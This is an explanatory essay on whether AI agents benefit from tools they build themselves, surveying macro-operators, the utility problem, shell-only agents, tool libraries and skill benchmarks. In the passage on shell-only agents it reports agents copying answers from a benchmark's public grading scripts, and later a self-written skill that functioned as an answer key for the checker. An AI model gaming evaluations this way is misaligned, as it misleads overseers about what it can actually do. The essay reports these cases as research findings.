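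Exploration improves with training. Qian and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on examples of careful searches and on pairs of responses, one grounded in the images and one misleading. Its score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, while its average search fell from about 19 turns to 6. The test shared no scenes, objects or parts with this training, so some of what the model learned applies to other objects. However, the test objects were everyday things that its original training had probably covered. The training and test problems also came from the same knowledge base, so the model may partly have learned the kind of answer GPT-5.2 prefers.

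If models only repeated common uses, they should do worse on rare ones. They did in the text version, where their scores depended more on how common a use was than people's scores did. In the image version, the models did no better on more natural uses than on unusual ones.

The knowledge base may be better evidence about Roli and colleagues' argument than the test scores. A program wrote tens of thousands of uses that no programmer had listed, and people rated the official solutions to a sample of the problems 3.80 out of 5 for feasibility and 3.92 for creativity. But nobody checked how many of the uses were already in GPT-5.2's training text. A test built from uses that a language model generated also can't include any that no language model can generate.

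### A test with unfamiliar objects

A better test would use objects whose relevant properties no text describes. Yiu and colleagues discuss an experiment on cause and effect that comes close. It uses a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Depending on the version, activating it takes a single block or a combination. Because both the machine and the word "blicket" are new, participants can't rely on what others have told them. Even four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by trying them. Language models of the time struggled, but they received written records of what the children had done and could not choose their own trials.

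A version for new uses could start with an object made after the model's training ended. Suppose engineers build a rubbery disc that grips glass when damp and lets go when dry, and nobody publishes a description of it. The agent first uses the disc as a doorstop. Later it has to lift a sheet of glass, using any of the disc, some water and several useless objects. It can try anything and observe the results.

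The disc should be a physical object, or at least be simulated using general physical laws. If the simulation contained a rule that the disc can lift glass, Roli and colleagues could fairly object that the use was in the ontology from the start. The experimenters should accept any method that lifts the glass safely, not only the one they had in mind. They would also need to test people with the same information and number of trials, and a program that acts at random, since an agent that does no better than the random program has only been lucky. Repeating the test with further tasks for the same disc would show whether the agent finds one new use or keeps finding more.

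For a coding agent, the unfamiliar object could be a program written for the test and documented only for its intended purpose. A file compressor, for example, might produce unusually small output when given two files that share long passages. An agent that later had to find copied text in a private archive could discover this by experiment and build a copy detector around the compressor. Compression is already a known way of comparing files, so a real test would need a program whose side effect has no published counterpart.

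If an agent passed such tests, Roli and colleagues could keep their claim only by using "ontology" in the broad sense, which makes the claim compatible with any behavior we could observe in an agent. If people kept succeeding where agents failed, that would be evidence of a real difference between people and agents, but it wouldn't show that the difference holds for every possible algorithm.

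## The view that built tools are shortcuts within a fixed range

One reason to doubt that tools widen an agent's repertoire is that the agent writes them using primitive actions, and a running tool carries out steps that the agent could have taken one by one. The MARC parser, for example, opens a file, reads some bytes and prints a few fields, and an agent with a shell could do each of these things by typing commands. On this view, building the parser saves effort but doesn't extend the range of things the agent can do. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about what algorithms in general can do.

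The view applies only to tools that an agent builds from what it already has. A tool that someone else supplies may give the agent access to something new, such as a company's calendar.

### Macro-operators

Planning researchers worked on such shortcuts long before language models existed. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, describes how STRIPS, a planning program for robots, replaced the specific objects in a finished plan with variables and stored the result as a single "macro action" for later problems. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, defined a macro-operator as a sequence of a problem's primitive operators. By this definition, a macro-operator can reach only states that the primitives could already reach.

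One of Korf's examples is the Eight Puzzle, a three-by-three frame with eight numbered tiles and a gap. If the gap is in the centre, four slides (right, down, left, up) move tile 1 from the middle of the top row to the top left corner and return the gap to the centre. Korf's program stored these four slides as one macro.

Rubik's Cube shows how much a macro can reduce searching. The cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so a computer making a million twists per second would take 700,000 years on average to solve it by brute force. Measuring progress after each twist doesn't help much, because positioning the remaining pieces usually means moving ones already in place. Korf tried four measures of progress on a smaller cube, and none had a positive correlation with the distance from the solution. A macro may disturb the finished pieces, but by its last twist it has restored them and put one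 more in place, so progress is visible after each macro even though it isn't after each twist.

Korf's program needs one macro for each position that a piece might have to be moved from. The number of macros is therefore the sum of the pieces' possible positions, while the number of arrangements can be as large as their product. A puzzle with ten pieces that can each be in ten positions has up to ten billion arrangements but needs only about 100 macros. For the full cube, the program learned 238 macros in under 15 minutes. It uses them to solve a cube in 86 twists on average, compared with 125 for ten people Korf surveyed.

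The macros shorten the search, but they can make the solution longer. On the smaller cube, the shortest solutions average about 9 twists, while solutions that use the macros take 27.

The drop from 700,000 years to 15 minutes also overstates the benefit of storing macros. Korf shows that learning the whole set takes about as long as solving one puzzle with the same method, which divides the problem into subgoals and searches from both ends. Most of the drop therefore comes from the method, and storage saves time only from the second cube onwards. Without stored macros, solving a thousand cubes at 15 minutes each would take about ten days of searching, whereas a program that keeps its macros searches once and then looks up the moves.

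### When stored shortcuts slow a search down

Suppose an agent has 10 primitive actions and a task takes 12 steps. A blind search has 10¹² candidate sequences. If the solution repeats one four-step pattern three times, and the agent already has a tool for that pattern, it needs only three steps, each chosen from 11 actions. That leaves 11³ = 1,331 candidates, about 750 million times fewer.

On a task where the pattern never occurs, the tool only adds a wrong option at every step. The number of candidates grows by a factor of 1.1¹², or about 3, to 11¹². Ten useless tools double the options at each step and multiply the number of candidates by 2¹² = 4,096.

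If the agent always includes the tool in its search, the tool has to help on about 68% of tasks before it reduces the average amount of searching. The tasks it doesn't fit account for nearly all of the searching, so tripling the search they require outweighs even an enormous reduction on the other tasks.

This became known as the utility problem, in which what a program learns can slow it down. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, warned that programs that save their plans risk being overwhelmed by them. His program MORRIS saved part of a plan only if it used that part often or if the part helped with a difficult subproblem. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, add that a program has to be selective in using macros as well as in acquiring them. The agent in the example could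 first try all 1,331 three-step sequences and stop using the tool if none worked, which would lose it almost nothing on tasks where the tool is useless.

With hundreds of tools, an agent must spend effort just working out which ones suit a task. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states the general condition that the total benefit of applying learned knowledge must exceed the total effort of checking whether it applies.

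### Libraries as compression

The same trade-off appears if we measure the length of a written solution in bits, or yes-or-no choices. Choosing one of 10 equally likely actions takes about 3.3 bits, so the 12-step solution takes about 40. With the tool, the solution takes about 24 bits: about 10 for three choices among 11 actions, and another 13 to define the tool. If the pattern occurred only once in a 12-step solution, defining and using the tool would take 44 bits instead of 40.

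On the task where the tool is useless, each choice takes slightly more bits than before, and the solution needs 1.65 more bits in total. Since 2 to the power of 1.65 is about 3, this matches the roughly threefold increase in search length. Once a tool exists, it shortens a blind search exactly when it shortens the description of the solution.

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that learns a library of program components by alternating between solving problems and two "sleep" phases. In one phase, it consolidates parts of the programs it has found into new components. In the other, it generates "fantasy" programs from its library and uses them to train a neural network to predict which components a new task will need. The network reduces the utility problem because the system spends little of its search on components the network rates as unlikely.

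Library learning of this kind fits the shortcut view well. Every new component abbreviates something the system's language could already express, and it is useful only if the tasks share patterns.

### Search with a language model's guidance

The tool shortens the search much less for a language model, which doesn't try actions blindly. Suppose the model picks the right next action 90% of the time and can start again whenever a complete attempt fails. The 12-step task then takes about 3.5 attempts on average with primitives and 1.4 with the tool. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.6, compared with 750 million for a blind search.

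Guidance also makes useless tools less harmful. If ten useless tools together account for 1% of the model's choices, the number of attempts rises by about 13%, not by a factor of 4,096. But if their descriptions are confusing enough to lower the model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the task takes about four times as many attempts. Reading the descriptions also uses tokens, even if the model never calls the tools.

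Tools become valuable again on long tasks. If each action succeeds 90% of the time, a 100-step task takes about 38,000 attempts one step at a time, but only about 14 when done in 25 calls to four-step tools. These figures overstate the attempts both agents would need, since real agents see the result of each action and can correct mistakes. They still suggest that a capable model will gain little from extra tools on short tasks.

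### Agents with only a shell

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on office work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted 174 tasks at a simulated software company and 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. On the company tasks, Opus scored 69.4% with only a shell and 44.9% with 60 specialised tools instead, such as one for sending chat messages.

This gap isn't direct evidence for or against the shortcut view, because the shell gave agents access to things that the specialised tools didn't. During development, agents with a shell even copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts until the researchers blocked access.

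When Mak and colleagues added the specialised tools to agents that already had a shell, average scores changed by −0.6 percentage points on the company tasks and −0.2 on the professional ones. When they instead encouraged the agents to build and keep their own tools, the changes were −1.6 and −0.2. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The specialised tools did raise token use by 35% to 116%, depending on the model and benchmark, much as one would expect from the utility problem.

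Another of their comparisons changed only how agents could combine a fixed set of actions. One version had to call the specialised tools directly. The other had no shell but could write programs that called the same tools in sequences and loops. The programs cut token use by 15% to 57%. The average score rose by 3.5 points on the company tasks and did not clearly change on the professional ones. So letting agents combine the same actions in programs mostly reduced token use, as the shortcut view predicts.

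A tool library adds little to a shell on such tasks, because the shell already lets an agent combine commands into shortcuts. On the company tasks, 94% of shell calls used syntax for combining operations, and the typical call contained four commands. The median task took only about 13 calls.

Many specialised tools also add very little to what shell commands can already do. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared the tools of three software agents and found that the tools mostly performed basic jobs such as viewing and editing files. One agent, MASAI, had a special tool for listing a folder's contents, which the shell command `ls` already does.

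Less capable models can benefit much more from such tools. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a shell alone with a shell plus seven tools for reading, editing and searching files and fetching web pages. Both versions had the same planning and memory tools. They tested models on SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks). The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

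| Model | SWE-bench, shell and tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, shell and tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest Nemotron model could in principle have done everything through the shell, but 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after it tried to call unavailable tools. The largest Nemotron did better with the shell alone, though its gain on Terminal-Bench was not statistically significant. It also cost 53% less on SWE-bench. With the shell alone, Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench, where about a third of its runs ended without editing a file. Its gain on Terminal-Bench was also not statistically significant.

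These results fit the idea that a tool helps most when the model can't easily find the equivalent commands itself. But the specialised editing tools also checked the agent's changes for errors, which the plain shell did not, so error checking may explain part of the results.

Other comparisons also found larger effects on cost than on success. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with their usual tools, with only a shell, and with only a tool for running code. Pass rates were statistically tied on both kinds of task tested, but costs differed. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that two small scaffolds were 5 to 28 times cheaper than five general-purpose ones and failed less often, though on only one software task.

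### One model under two scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can still greatly affect success. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The two setups achieved their best scores at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard run cost about $26,000, and the Provider Adapter run cost about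 $17,000.

The model matters at least as much as the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. Replacing Sol with Astra under that harness added 55 points, and then switching to the Provider Adapter added 36 more at the same reasoning setting. The sizes of these gains depend on the order of the changes, because Sol might have gained much less or much more from the Provider Adapter, and Astra's score had little room left to rise.

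Both scaffolds offered the same game moves, so the second didn't enlarge the set of move sequences Astra could have played. It changed how much Astra could use its own earlier work when choosing moves. This supports the claim that a fixed set of actions can give very different results, but it isn't evidence about tools that agents build, because people designed both scaffolds.

Astra created shortcuts of its own. Under the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded changes to two of a game's mechanisms. The notation compressed the notes but added no moves. In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, where it could run code, Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the routes of moving guards. ARC Prize describes these tools but gives no score for the runs, so there is evidence that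 Astra builds tools for unfamiliar games but not of how much the tools help.

### When cheaper means possible

Opponents of the shortcut view can accept all of this and reply that a large enough reduction in the resources a task needs changes what an agent can do, if we count only what its resources allow, as Lin and Xu do with feasible strategies. A program that would have to search for 700,000 years to solve a cube cannot solve it in any practical sense.

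Supporters can answer that a larger token budget would do the same job as the tool, and nobody thinks that more tokens give an agent new actions. This answer works if the saving has a fixed limit. The MARC parser's saving never exceeds a factor of 101, so an agent with 101 times the budget could manage without it.

The answer fails if the computation a tool saves grows quickly with the size of the task. In the blind search, each further repetition of the four-step pattern multiplies the candidates by 10,000 without the tool but only by 11 with it. A computer that checks a billion sequences per second would need up to 26 seconds to find a solution with ten repetitions if it had the tool. Without the tool it would need up to 3 × 10²³ years, a difference no budget could make up. For the model that is right 90% of the time, the multipliers fall to about 1.5 and 1.1, so the gap grows far more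 slowly.

As with the robot that had to open a coconut, how much a tool helps depends largely on how soon the agent can tell that a step was right. If it could check every step, the original 12-step task would take at most 120 tries with primitives and 33 with the tool, and the saving would stay below a factor of four however long the task became. Supporters of the shortcut view have a strong case in settings like this, which include much ordinary programming, where an error message often appears at once. Their opponents have the better case where the agent can't tell whether it is on the right track until it has completed the whole task.

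The shortcut view also assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent chooses its next action. This is true of sliding-tile puzzles and turn-based games, but not of a falling object. An agent that takes several seconds to choose each action can't balance a pole by choosing motor commands one at a time. But it could write a controller that sends hundreds of these commands per second, each of them a primitive action.

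Supporters of this view can reply that running a program is a primitive action for any agent with a shell. But this reply puts every program the computer could run within the agent's starting range, so the claim that built tools stay within that range is true but rules out very little.

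## Whether agents reuse and benefit from the tools they make

CUAWright's agent ran only about a quarter of its programs in more than one command, but that count covers reuse within single tasks. Other researchers have tested whether agents call their tools on later tasks, and whether they then solve more of those tasks. Both measurements are necessary because an agent can ignore good tools, or improve for reasons unrelated to them.

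### One tool for many similar problems

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported an early success in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. They had GPT-4 write a Python function for each of six types of problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, then used the functions on new problems of the same types.

To make a tool, GPT-4 looked at three solved problems and wrote a function meant to solve any problem of that type. It then used three more problems to write tests, which also served as examples of how to turn a question into a function call. In one task, a set of clues fixes the order of five objects. GPT-4's function checks every possible order against the clues, so GPT-3.5 only has to translate the clues into arguments. The table shows accuracy on 240 new problems per task.

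| Task | GPT-3.5 without the tool | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Tracking five objects through a series of swaps | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
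| Finding a time for a meeting | 18.9% | 100.0% | 55.6% |

The tools worked on problems that GPT-4 had not seen when it wrote them, so this is real reuse. But the design made reuse almost certain, because the researchers sorted the problems by type and gave GPT-3.5 the right tool for each type. When a model chose the tools for a mixed stream of problems, it chose correctly 95% of the time, though it only had to distinguish six types.

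Part of the gain also comes from running code, since without the tool the models had to reason in words or answer directly. A better comparison would have been GPT-3.5 writing a new program for every problem. GPT-3.5 could not have made all the tools itself. On three of the six tasks, all five of its attempts failed, mostly because the functions it wrote were too specific to the examples.

### Large libraries with almost no reuse

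Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems that work on more varied mathematical problems. LEGO-Prover writes proofs that the program Isabelle checks step by step, and it stores lemmas (smaller proven statements) for later proofs. TroVE answers maths questions by writing Python programs, and it stores helper functions. Both systems' developers had reported gains in accuracy.

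LEGO-Prover accumulated more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were in the model's input when it wrote its successful proofs. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. The researchers also searched for the lemmas' names alone, in case the model had reworded the lemmas, and found six names that occurred in two proofs.

TroVE's developers had not released their records, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again. TroVE generates 15 answers to each question and selects the most common one. It produces five answers without the library, five by writing a new helper function, and five by using a stored one. After 3,201 questions, the libraries contained 15 functions. Two of these had contributed to later correct answers, a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once.

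Stored tools might still help indirectly, for instance if the model uses a lemma as a guide to a similar proof. The researchers therefore removed reuse altogether. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate store for each problem, and on 12 problems it solved only one fewer than the original system. For TroVE, they replaced the five attempts that used the library with more attempts of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

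Twelve problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit for LEGO-Prover. The TroVE comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that TroVE's gains came from something other than its library, probably voting over many answers.

The models in these systems were weak by later standards. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. These models could use a lemma when they had one, and GPT-4o-mini copied one word for word in 13 of its 189 successful proofs. But across 273 successful proofs by the three models, no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems.

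The researchers also looked for looser borrowing by measuring what share of each lemma's words would have to be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear, in order, within a proof. Lemmas retrieved for the model were closer to the resulting proof than other lemmas in the library, but they were no more likely to resemble the proofs of two different problems.

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover beat Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that asks the model for a proof directly, when both had the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini, partly because other processes keep refining its library in the background. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and Draft-Sketch-Prove 23.1% with equal attempts, but LEGO-Prover's figure fell to 23.8% at equal cost. With o3-mini on a tenth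 of the problems, LEGO-Prover led 27.8% to 19.4% with equal attempts but trailed 15.3% to 19.4% at equal cost. Most of the library's apparent benefit therefore came from spending more on each problem.

Neither study shows that language models cannot build reusable tools. After inspecting TroVE's questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the questions have little in common beyond what Python's standard packages already provide. If so, agents had little reason to reuse tools on them. Cai and colleagues' reported success fits this explanation, since one function in their work suited 240 problems. The 2025 study proposes generating test problems from a known library, so that researchers know which tools an agent should discover.

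### Skills that agents write before solving a task

A skill can include general instructions as well as code, so it might apply to more varied tasks than a single function. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including science, finance and software. It ran each of 18 combinations of model and scaffold with and without human-written skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

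Some of the largest gains came where a skill supplied a procedure that the agents didn't think of. In one task, agents use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which specifies the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods, they passed 68.5% of the time. The average gain is probably higher than in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and took skills only from the top quarter for quality.

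SkillsBench also tested skills written by agents, using three of its combinations of agent and model. In one session, an agent read the task and looked at its files, then wrote skills without solving the task. In a second session, an agent with no memory of the first tried to solve the task with only those skills. Pass rates were lower than without any skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 points for Codex with GPT-5.5, and 11.5 points for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier version of SkillsBench reported a smaller drop, so the size of the loss may depend on details of the test.

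To find the causes, Li and colleagues read the records of selected runs, mostly on tasks where results differed sharply between kinds of skills. The solving agent often did not open the skills. In 10 of 12 such runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, it did not list, read or mention them.

Claude Code sometimes wrote skills instead of completing the task, because the session for writing skills and the session for solving the task shared a single trial. In a task to convert a 3D model to another file format, the first session produced and checked a correct file. But it had been told not to solve the task, so it left the file in a temporary folder, and the trial ended before the second session delivered anything.

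When agents did use their skills, errors stated confidently in those skills could spoil otherwise correct work. In one task, the agent had to find the mass of a scanned object. It wrote in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them, so its answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill for the same task warns against this assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the error was partly due to the task.

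These causes do not fully explain the losses. Unread skills explain why scores did not rise, but not why they fell, because a skill cannot mislead a solver that never opens it. Some runs were missing from the results, but even if the researchers counted them as failures, that would explain at most about 1 point of the deficit for Codex and 3 points for Gemini CLI.

The task selection also put self-written skills at a disadvantage. The benchmark favours tasks where outside expertise helps, and an agent that lacks this expertise when solving a task usually also lacks it when writing the skill.

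### Skills that agents distil from a success

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result on 75 of SkillsBench's tasks. Its agent, also called MUSE-Autoskill, first attempted each task without skills. If it succeeded, it turned the record of that attempt into a skill, then attempted the same task five more times with the skill. The researchers tested Codex and Claude Code the same way, and all three agents used GPT-5.5. A task counted as zero if the agent had produced no usable skill for it.

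The table compares the two studies. Li and colleagues report pass rates, while Lin and colleagues report average scores that can include partial credit.

| Study | Agent and model | No skills | Self-made skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
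| Lin and colleagues | Claude Code, GPT-5.5 | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | MUSE-Autoskill, GPT-5.5 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

Both studies tested Codex with GPT-5.5, which scored similarly in each without skills. When it used skills it had made itself, its score fell by 11.3 points in one study and rose by 2.7 in the other. This difference is therefore more likely due to how the agents made their skills than to the model or the tasks.

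The most important difference is probably that the agent in Lin and colleagues' test recorded a procedure that had just worked, while the agent in Li and colleagues' test wrote down one that it had not carried out in full. In Lin and colleagues' test, an attempt that used the wrong unit for the scanned object would have failed, so the agent would not have made a skill from it. This may also give the agent an unrealistic advantage. If the benchmark's checker decided which attempts succeeded, the agent received information that it often could not get in ordinary work.

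Lin and colleagues also tested each skill on the task it came from, which they acknowledge may overstate the gains. They inspected 50 of MUSE-Autoskill's skills and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. Li and colleagues found a more extreme case. In their test, the clearest success with a self-written skill came from one that was effectively an answer key, because it named the faulty parts of a particular web page and listed every element that the checker would examine.

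Finally, Lin and colleagues' procedure produces skills only for tasks that the agent can already solve at least sometimes. MUSE-Autoskill made usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. The published averages imply that it had scored zero on the other 28 without skills, so counting them as zero again did not lower its average. In Li and colleagues' test, agents wrote skills for nearly every task, including ones they didn't know how to solve.

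On the 47 tasks, MUSE-Autoskill scored 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with its own. On the remaining 28, human-written skills raised its score from zero to about 24%. The higher overall average with human-written skills therefore comes entirely from tasks the agent could not solve by itself. In this experiment, self-made skills made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do, while human-written skills also let it solve some new ones. A self-made skill might also let the agent solve a different, harder task, but the experiment did not test this.

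MUSE-Autoskill's skills helped another agent, Hermes, which had not taken part in making them. Hermes's score rose from 37.2% to 51.9% with these skills, compared with 48.0% with human-written ones. Skills made by Codex did not help it. On a separate benchmark of 100 problems, MUSE-Autoskill solved 43 without skills, 48 with its own and 72 with human-written ones, so the advantage its skills had on familiar tasks did not extend to this benchmark.

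Even a successful skill doesn't save tokens overall until the agent has used it several times. MUSE-Autoskill typically used 364,000 tokens to make a skill. A typical run then took 499,000 tokens instead of 579,000, so the agent would have to use the skill about five times to recover the tokens used to make it. Codex finished faster with its own skills but used 922,000 tokens per run instead of 325,000, so it would never recover the tokens used to make them.

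### Tools with the right interface and the wrong behaviour

A score on the final task does not show whether the agent made a bad tool or used a good one badly. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-making separately. Models received a description of what users need and had to decide which tools to offer, specify the arguments and write a server, a program that makes the tools available to agents. The researchers used 9,441 tests to compare the results with 86 existing servers containing 508 tools. The table shows scores for three OpenAI models that wrote everything in one pass.

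| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server lists its tools in a valid format | 77.9% | 86.0% | 82.6% |
| Server starts and keeps responding | 20.9% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Interfaces match the existing tools | 17.5% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Tools pass ordinary tests | 8.9% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Tools pass strict tests with unusual or invalid input | 4.9% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Agent's success, relative to using the existing tools | 15.3% | 33.0% | 37.2% |

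For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, the largest drop comes between the interface and the ordinary tests. These models could usually tell what interface a tool should have, but often wrote code that behaved wrongly. Failures on unusual input matter especially for reuse. A catalogue parser may handle every record in the task the agent wrote it for, then fail in a later task on the first record with a missing author.

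The tests may be too strict in some cases, because a general description of users' needs allows more than one reasonable design. The model also has to write everything in one pass, so it can't run its code and repair it, as tool-building agents usually can. But in Cai and colleagues' experiment with older models, error messages helped the model correct its mistakes in only 2 of 60 trials.

### The cost of a large library

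A growing library can make an agent perform worse even if every tool works. This is a new form of the utility problem that planning researchers found with stored macros. If each tool's description takes 100 tokens, reading 240 of them takes 24,000 tokens, about as many as the MARC parser saves on 13 records.

In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a model with tools they supplied themselves, increasing the number from 30 to 240 while keeping the tasks the same. Accuracy fell to 34.5% when the model saw every tool, but stayed at 53.8% or above when it saw only a subset chosen for each type of task. They report this comparison only for Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, and more capable models may cope better with long lists of tools.

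Giving a model a badly chosen subset of tools can be worse than giving it the full list. In a test with 15 tools, Qwen2.5-7B was right 69.6% of the time with all of them available. With only a subset chosen by searching the tools' descriptions, its accuracy fell to between 19.3% and 38.1%, depending on the search method. Many of the tasks need several tools in sequence, so leaving out one can cause failure.

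Zhang and colleagues therefore choose tools by their effect on the agent's earlier answers. Let y be the answer that the agent gave to a request, h the record of the session, and h₋ₛ the same record without the output of tool s. The score of the tool on that request is

I(s) = L(y | h) − L(y | h₋ₛ)

where L is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the answer. If removing the tool's output makes the answer much less likely, the tool gets a high score. The method averages these scores over requests of the same type and keeps the tools with the highest averages. In the test with 15 tools, this improved the accuracy of all eight models, by 3.8 to 25.0 points over showing them every tool.

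The score measures how much the model relied on a tool, not whether the tool was right. A script that wrongly converted the scanned object's measurements could score highly, because the wrong answer depended on it. Zhang and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers often gave similar rankings of tools, which reduces this concern for their tasks. However, they used correct answers to decide how many tools to keep.

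Other agents merge and prune the tools in their libraries. Lin and colleagues' MUSE-Autoskill can merge overlapping skills and remove those that keep failing or go unused. Their main results are for the whole system, so it is unclear how much merging or pruning contributes. A merged tool may need a longer description and more arguments than the tools it replaces. Pruning could remove a tool that is rarely used but still needed, such as a converter that an archive uses only for its annual report.

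Human-written skills also seem to help less when there are many of them. In Li and colleagues' study, skills raised scores by 18.0 points on tasks with one skill and 19.0 on tasks with two or three, but only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. On the five tasks with the longest instructions, the gain was 0.7 points. The groups contain different tasks, so the amount of material may not be the cause.

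### What a fair test has to hold constant

To isolate the effect of keeping tools, researchers can compare two versions of an agent with the same model, scaffold and instructions, one that keeps its library and one whose library they empty after each task. If writing general functions helps the agent think, both versions will benefit, so any difference between them comes from having the earlier tools. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues came close to this design when they modified LEGO-Prover.

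Both versions also need the same total budget, including the tokens used to make, test, store and find tools. An equal number of attempts isn't enough, as the LEGO-Prover results show. Feedback has to be equal as well, so if one version learns from the checker which attempts succeeded, the other should too.

Later tasks should resemble earlier ones without repeating them, and researchers should know how much the tasks have in common. Otherwise, a high score may come from remembering details of an earlier task, and a lack of reuse may only mean that the agent had no relevant tool to reuse. Scoring each task separately would also show whether the agent becomes more reliable on tasks it could already solve or starts to solve others.

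Researchers should record whether the agent finds, opens and runs each tool, so that they don't mistake an unread tool for a useless one. They could test how much of any change comes from the longer input by replacing the tools with irrelevant text of the same length. Li and colleagues recommend such controls for future work. Researchers could also give the agent tools written by experts. If the experts' tools helped and the agent's own did not, the problem would lie in how the agent makes tools. If neither helped, the tasks might not need tools, or the agent might be bad at using them.

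Such a test needs many runs because the effects may be small. If an agent solves about half of its tasks, two independent groups would need roughly 2,100 runs each to bring the margin of error on their difference down to 3 percentage points. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number, but 12 problems are far too few.

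## Whether an agent's stock of tools keeps growing

An agent that reuses its tools may still stop adding useful ones. Researchers study this by running a system for many rounds and recording what it adds or how its scores change. A finite run can provide evidence about whether growth was slowing and what was limiting it, but it can't prove that growth would continue forever.

### What a finite run can show

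Suppose one agent has 12 ln(1 + t/10) useful tools after t rounds, and another has 30(1 − e^(−t/38)). Both have about 26 tools after 80 rounds, and their totals never differ by more than two tools before then. Their growth rates at round 80 are also similar, with the first agent adding a tool about every eight rounds and the second about every ten. But the first agent's total has no upper limit and would reach about 55 after 1,000 rounds, while the second agent's would never exceed 30.

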